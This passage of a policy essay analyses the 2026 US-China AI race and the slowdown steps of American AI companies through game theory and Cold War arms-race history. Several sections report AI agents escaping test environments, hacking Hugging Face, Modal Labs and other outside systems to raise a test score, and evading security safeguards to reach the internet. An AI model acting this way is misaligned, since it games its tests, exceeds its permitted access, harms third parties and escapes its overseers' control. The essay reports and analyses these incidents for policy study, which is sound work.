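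The best evidence is therefore what China does when it can get chips, and its companies and government behave differently. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. So Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get at home. Yet few Chinese orders followed when Washington allowed licensed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said this was because China is trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This suggests that China's government cares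 more about independence from American suppliers than about sprinting to superintelligence, since a government in such a sprint would probably have let its companies buy every chip on offer.

China's army is already buying AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. Anthropic fears that China could gain a military advantage with slightly worse models by adopting them faster. Ding thinks this is unlikely. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between its armed forces and civilian industry.

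### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* is a Stanford University forum on the May summit. One contributor wrote that Beijing might want rules because it feared that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. The contributor expected Beijing to pursue safeguards and faster development at once, because it also saw AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

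In September, at the end of Xi's three-day visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Chinese officials confirmed both, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and the dialogue was due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two months after the announcement, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

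The hotline is useful, but it reveals little about which game the two countries are in, because two countries in a deadlock would want one too. Warning the other side that a model has escaped or that an attack was an accident helps both avoid a war that neither wants, and neither has to slow down to do it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and continued the nuclear arms race for more than two decades.

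In October China took a step that looks more competitive, proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the use abroad of models that contain these technologies, but would not stop foreigners from accessing the models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reported that China would also ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI that writes malicious code and models trained on sensitive Chinese data. The proposal came while the two governments were making progress in their AI safety talks, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

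The draft fits the strategy of spreading Chinese AI while protecting the technology behind it, and follows years of American controls on chips. Each government probably considers its own controls defensive and the other's hostile, as in a security dilemma. A ban on exporting tools for malicious code differs because it also protects other countries from criminals.

Washington tightened its rules again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent advanced chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two presidents held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over chips remained unresolved. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects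 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Each government already has a reason to keep its own generals in charge of its weapons, so both give up little by making this promise. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

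### How much slowdown can a lead buy?

Amodei has tried to reconcile a slowdown with the contest against China. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he said that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, because AI has so much economic and military value. But with a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He wanted export controls because they widen the lead by slowing China, whereas racing faster leaves less time for safety. This resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

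Amodei would spend a quarter of the lead, though his figures are a rough guess. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, a quarter of it is about six weeks, so there is little room now.

Alexander's estimate seems at first to contradict this. He calculated that safety rules would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, shrinking an American advantage in computing power from 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1. He was considering bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that such tests might cost $25 million, or about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that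 delays and paperwork would raise the total to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for future rules such as outside audits.

Both estimates are reasonable because they concern different things. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, his figures convert to months and days as follows. The chip sales come from a 2025 scenario by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the American advantage falls to about 2 to 1.

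| What happens | A 12-month lead becomes | A 24-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 12 months less 3 days | 24 months less 6 days |
| American companies stop for six months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Chip sales cut the computing advantage from 10:1 to 2:1 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

Fear of China is therefore a poor argument against the safety laws that American states have passed, but a much better one against a long pause by the United States alone. Alexander does not defend such a pause, and he notes that even the campaign group Pause AI mainly wants an international one. He also thinks safety rules could help the United States stay ahead, because they push companies to protect their models from spies.

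The lead in models is shorter than the one to two years that Alexander's comparison implies. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. If that is right, a slowdown would use up the lead less quickly than the table suggests, because a company that advances by copying can catch up with the leader but then has nothing left to copy. The United States might then lose its lead during a pause without falling far behind. Relying on this would be risky for American companies, because Anthropic also calls China's researchers world-class.

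The United States also might not use a larger lead to work on safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and "the lead is growing". A country using its lead to slow down would expect the lead to shrink. Amodei's argument depends on the government choosing at some point to stop widening the lead, which a government in a prisoner's dilemma would not do.

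Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites *Racing to the Precipice*, but the passage he quotes is about the number of competitors, and the paper's result about leads supports Amodei.

Anthropic and the economics blogger Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, both claim that China would cooperate more readily if it were further behind. The evidence from nuclear arms control is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control and continued its own project. The first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But in 1963, when the United States was well ahead, both countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that keeps it there, though it may accept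 limits that burden both sides about equally.

### Three earlier races

The American fear of a "missile gap" shows that an arms race can long outlast the mistaken belief that fed it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961, analysts put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high.

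By then Kennedy had already sped up American missile production, and his administration later planned a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, whose weakness was now public, built more intercontinental missiles and overtook the United States around 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

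The American belief in a missile gap closely resembles American beliefs about a Chinese superintelligence project, with two differences. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake about missiles, while China's published plans point away from a superintelligence project. Satellites could also count missiles, but nothing comparable can measure the abilities of unreleased AI models. The missile gap is stronger evidence that beliefs start races than that correcting those beliefs is enough to stop one, because by the time the Americans knew the truth, the Soviet Union had a real reason to catch up.

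The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a rarer case in which a government learned that its rival was not racing. The project began largely out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project the next month because its purpose had gone. He later wrote that many colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity and that others feared for their careers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his team had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than in the period after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

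By the tests described earlier, the United States acted like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, because it kept racing after its rival had stopped. Money already spent may have played a part, as it does in the AI companies' contracts for computing power. But momentum alone is a weak explanation. The United States was still fighting Japan, on which it used the bombs in August 1945, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The bomb also posed little danger to the country that built it, once calculations had shown that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The example is therefore a good guide to how governments would treat AI if they thought it safe for its owner, but not if they thought it might escape control.

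Advocates of racing can point to biological weapons, where one side's restraint did not stop the other. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. The West learned much more when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

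The Soviet Union may simply have preferred cheating alone (T) to mutual restraint (R). But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, some of them may have been in an assurance game but unable, without inspections, to learn that the United States had stopped.

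The Americans lost little by holding back, because Nixon's advisers had judged germ weapons unreliable in war and nuclear weapons a sufficient deterrent. Giving up germ weapons while the Soviet Union secretly kept them (S) was not much worse than both countries having them (P), so the United States did not need to trust the Soviet Union. Whether AI is similar depends on Fearon's argument. If nuclear weapons also deter a country with better AI, a secret Chinese or American programme would be dangerous but survivable. If they don't, a single successful deception could settle the contest. An AI programme would be harder to conceal than a germ laboratory, since it needs a lot of electricity and many thousands of advanced chips. But a data centre training a forbidden model could pass for a commercial one as easily as Biopreparat's plants could pass for makers of vaccines and medicines.

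## What happened when AI companies said they would slow down together?

Between June and November 2026, the leading American AI companies went from asking for a slowdown to taking a few steps towards one. This is the closest the AI race has come to a natural experiment. A clean test would have had one company visibly hold back while its rivals decided what to do. Instead, outsiders could verify little of the restraint, and the companies were also dealing with hacking incidents, share sales and a White House that opposed a slowdown.

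### The appeals of June and July

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The appeal bound nobody, so Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making it. A company had reason to make such an appeal whether it would slow down with its rivals or take advantage of their slowing down.

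OpenAI did stop training for a time that summer, but only after an accident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The pause might have started a wider slowdown if rivals had only been waiting for someone to go first. But it was weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down, because OpenAI had a security failure to fix and rivals could expect it to resume training afterwards.

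More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the time Axios reported on it, and the number later rose to 1,386. They asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The "intense competitive pressure" they described explains why no company wants to stop alone, which means that S is low, but it doesn't show what a company would do if the others stopped. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Signing might have been risky for an employee whose company disagreed, but Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

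### Nine hours in September

Amodei gave two reasons for the essay he published on Saturday 12 September. AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking its computers.

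Both reasons concern the danger, and neither requires more trust in rivals. Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, so extra time would have been of little use. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the games' terms, his payoff from mutual restraint (R) had risen.

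Berkowitz reports that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier appeals from the industry, replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. These endorsements required little sacrifice, perhaps especially from Musk, whose company trails the leaders and could gain from a slowdown that held them back. Their main value was that all four men now knew what the others had said in public. In an assurance game, that should make each somewhat more confident that the others would hold back.

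In his essay, Amodei also made one commitment that did not depend on his rivals. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the plan a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

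OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead, the clearest such case among AI companies that year. The case fits an assurance game, in which a company may choose to have its conduct verified even if its rivals do not. If a company in an assurance game is twice as likely to go first with verification as a company in a prisoner's dilemma, an observer who began with even odds should put the chance that Anthropic is in an assurance game at 67 percent. But OpenAI followed only partially, because its later agreements gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised.

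Anthropic may also have gained directly from admitting evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible because recruits, customers and journalists reward them for it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If responsible companies are rewarded in this way, a company can benefit from admitting evaluators whatever its rivals do, so taking that first step is weaker evidence of how it would respond to their restraint.

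### Sacks's dare and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied late on the same Saturday. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and complained about what they wanted in return. Amodei wanted Washington to make it legally safe for them to coordinate. Sacks told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that, as the companies at the frontier, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and that product liability already gave them reason to be careful.

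*白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the White House technology adviser told Bloomberg the following Monday that it felt as if the companies were bargaining with the government over a basic duty. He was open to transparency and audit rules if the auditors were truly independent. But he also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Trump dismissed warnings about runaway AI the same day and called the push for a slowdown politically motivated.

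Sacks was right that each company could slow down on its own, but the easy solution he proposed, an agreement between competitors not to build something, can break antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they trace the alleged agreement mainly to the essay and the public replies on 12 September, and its beginnings to the July statement. They argue that slower progress would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for.

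The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among rivals, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that a company may slow down by its own decision, or ask Congress or the White House for regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which held that plaintiffs cannot base a case on parallel conduct alone and need facts that suggest an actual agreement. A company may therefore slow down publicly, and its rivals may copy it.

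In an assurance game, this lawful route might be enough, because a company that sees its rivals hold back wants to do so too. But it is clumsy, because companies that cannot safely discuss how long to wait, or what counts as waiting, have to guess from each other's announcements. In a prisoner's dilemma, the route fails because rivals need a binding agreement. The legal risk therefore makes restraint harder in both games.

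Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman wrote on 14 September that OpenAI could begin pacing its AI development without legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI was already writing safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to greatly increase capability. Its earlier safety policies had mainly covered the release of finished models. A safety case can slow a company down if its engineers cannot show that the system is safe enough. But OpenAI writes its own safety cases, and Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

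### What OpenAI delayed

In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Later that month, OpenAI paused training for the second time that year. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again the previous weekend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that the pause affected OpenAI's most powerful models, after an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

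OpenAI's postponement of its share sale could have been a costly signal, because Anthropic raised more than $80 billion from its own sale in November and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. A private company also has fewer shareholders to satisfy, so the postponement may have made a later slowdown easier. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since Anthropic had just overtaken it and a public offering would have required it to disclose its losses in detail.

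The training pauses are harder to interpret. They are the only known times in the episode that a company interrupted training already under way, which is more than any company did in response to the appeals. But both pauses followed a security failure. OpenAI had reason to pause in any of the games, even if it expected its competitors to keep training, because continuing could have led to another breach, more lawsuits and stricter regulation.

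These pauses count against the extreme view that AI companies cannot tolerate falling behind for even a few days or weeks. OpenAI stopped training while it repaired its safeguards, so it could evidently accept a short pause on its own, at least when continuing visibly risked another accident.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House answered the calls for regulation with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that they accepted:

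- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

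None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models. The outside audits resemble the first step in Amodei's plan, but the accord leaves out the speed limits in the second. That omission probably explains why so many companies could sign. Nvidia, which sells more chips when its customers race, could sign without giving up any sales. A company in a deadlock, which prefers a race to mutual restraint, could accept these terms as easily as a company in an assurance game, so we can infer almost nothing from the signatures about which game the signatories were in.

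The accord could still matter later. If the companies ever agreed on a speed limit, auditors who already have access could check whether each company was keeping to it. The regular meetings also give rivals a government-endorsed forum, although a voluntary pact does not exempt them from antitrust law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start. Basu reports that Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

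On the same day, OpenAI announced a new personal assistant and other products that would let AI work more persistently and independently. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI had private evidence of danger but changed course only after the public incidents. This fits an assurance game, in which public news should matter more than private news, but embarrassment would produce the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma.

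### A delay without an incident

The next test came on 30 November, eleven weeks after Sacks's dare, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He added that no security incident had prompted the decision.

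He called the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. The second range is close to the quarter of the lead that Amodei, in early 2025, had proposed using for safety.

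Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay matters much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he suspects this is slightly too low. His estimate is low because Anthropic did not stop its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) also notes that the delay covers only pretraining. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can be better than the one that would have started in November.

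Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Amodei's figure of at least six weeks is how much longer customers may have to wait for the next model, and Anthropic would lose business if a rival released a better one first. Lifland's two or three days is an estimate of how much extra time the delay gives the world before AI becomes dangerous. If he is right, the delay gained very little time but may still have hurt Anthropic commercially. His estimate comes from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, and his group wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic does.

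Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The rule slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. If all the work had to wait 14 days, each cycle would take 104 days, which is 16 percent longer. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it by 47 percent. The real effect is smaller because researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

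Lifland takes this rule more seriously than the pretraining delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

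Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. According to Lotz, they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, as well as limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In her account, Anthropic's contribution that day was a delay rather than a proposal.

Both companies had kept releasing models. OpenAI launched a flagship model in September, and by November its GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both available. These releases do not prove that the calls for a slowdown were insincere. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting progress, and because companies train models well before releasing them, the autumn's models mostly reflect decisions made before the September essay. But a new release also pressures rivals to respond. Companies that had begun to trust one another might have spaced out their releases,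 and there was little sign of that by the end of November.

### Which steps were costly?

| Date in 2026 | Step | Cost to the company | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic called for a global way to pause | Almost none | Faster AI research with AI |
| July | OpenAI paused training | Unknown, since its length is unclear | Its agents hacked other companies |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed pacing | Almost none | Amodei's essay |
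| 12 September | Anthropic promised access to evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | No similar promise by a rival |
| 12 September | OpenAI postponed its share sale | Possibly large, but it sought private money | Months of security problems |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | Unknown | Its agents escaped again |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the accord | The cost of audits | Pressure for regulation |
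| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks on its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait | Two weeks' research use of each leading model | No similar rule at a rival |

Only Anthropic took steps that involved sacrifice and were neither a response to a recent accident nor part of a group agreement. None of the steps clearly followed a rival's verified restraint, which would be the best evidence for telling the two games apart. OpenAI's July pause came before the September calls, but Amodei presented it as a warning about the danger, not as restraint to match. Anthropic's delay began after OpenAI's second pause, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards.

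In either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a company would not usually delay while its rivals keep racing. Anthropic's delay suggests that it now considers rushing its next model worse than losing a few weeks, or that it expected to lose little by delaying. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the second reason explains much of the delay, which is then weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave in a year-long slowdown.

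Anthropic may have given up more by moving people. EconoTimes reports that it shifted technical staff to work on safeguards, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that moving researchers from capabilities to safety was one of several sacrifices in the essay. Skilled researchers are scarce, so moving them can slow the company's progress for as long as the transfer lasts. A company that only wanted to look cautious would give up less by postponing a training run that was not ready.

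### Sincerity, strategy or damage control?

The most favourable reading is that Anthropic wants mutual restraint and is trying to reassure its rivals. Its June appeal came before the Hugging Face incident became public, and it later opened itself to evaluators and adopted a waiting period before any rival did. Amodei says Anthropic's November delay, unlike OpenAI's training pauses, did not follow a security failure. A company in an assurance game might do all of this if it thought a visible first step would make the others more willing to follow. Amodei's refusal to support a full pause fits the same reading. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he would stop only if he decided nobody could build it safely.

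Mowshowitz is more doubtful in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that it doesn't always, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice. He also sees a contradiction in the Race to the Top. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic's rivals may copy its speed as well as its safety practices. In game terms, its attempt to raise other companies' standards also signals that it will keep racing.

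Sacks's suspicion that the companies wanted favourable rules has some support. In September, Amodei asked for legal permission to coordinate, and an industry that coordinates can also protect itself from newcomers. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly choosing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company with that motive would support mild rules to avoid harsh ones, so its support would be weak evidence that it preferred mild rules to a race.

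A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would more naturally ask for a single national law and a shield from lawsuits. In November, Amodei instead proposed a federal law that would set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that a company that complies should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The waiting period would fall hardest on the leading companies, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and rivals further behind would have time to catch up.

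Anthropic partly met Sacks's own standard, because it slowed one part of its work without waiting for the government. It also presented its voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles it wanted Congress to adopt, so they served its lobbying. Anthropic could have wanted both to slow down and to advance its lobbying, and a modest delay gives up little enough to serve both aims.

Damage control explains OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. Each of OpenAI's training pauses followed an escape by its agents, and its statements about safety became more specific as the incidents accumulated. Anthropic had incidents too, including four in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, and Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He denied that an incident prompted the November delay, but he could still have had a general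 fear of future ones. Fear of an accident is a real reason to slow down. If the companies come to believe that a hurried race threatens them directly, the payoffs change, and restraint serves their own interests too.

Lifland's main criticism is that the steps were too small, whatever the motive. He doubts that any unilateral American slowdown could make the risk very small, because he expects the safety work to take many years and the lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. This strategy suits a player who suspects it is in an assurance game but is unsure of its rival. The United States would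 give up far more than six weeks of pretraining, so the pause would reveal more about its intentions.

### What outsiders could not observe

The most important unknown is how fast the companies were developing models internally. Released models show only how fast a company was moving months earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how long its training pauses lasted, how many models they affected, or whether its researchers made up the lost time. There is even less public information about whether Google and SpaceXAI slowed anything after their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. Lotz names delays only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

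Outsiders also could not see the original schedules, so they could not tell whether Anthropic's run would have slipped anyway. An evaluator with employee-like access could compare the internal plans from before and after the decision. If METR or another evaluator published that comparison, rivals would have better evidence of restraint than an essay. Trade secrets might limit what the evaluator could publish, as they did in METR's October report.

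The 14-day rule is somewhat easier to check, because an evaluator could look for the date when researchers first used a new model for capability work. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time.

Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January. If OpenAI or Google postpones a comparable run before then, without having had an accident of its own, it will be the first time in this episode that one company has visibly responded to another's delay by delaying too. If neither does and Anthropic starts on schedule, we still won't know which of the two games the companies are playing, because a company in an assurance game also resumes racing when no other company slows down with it.
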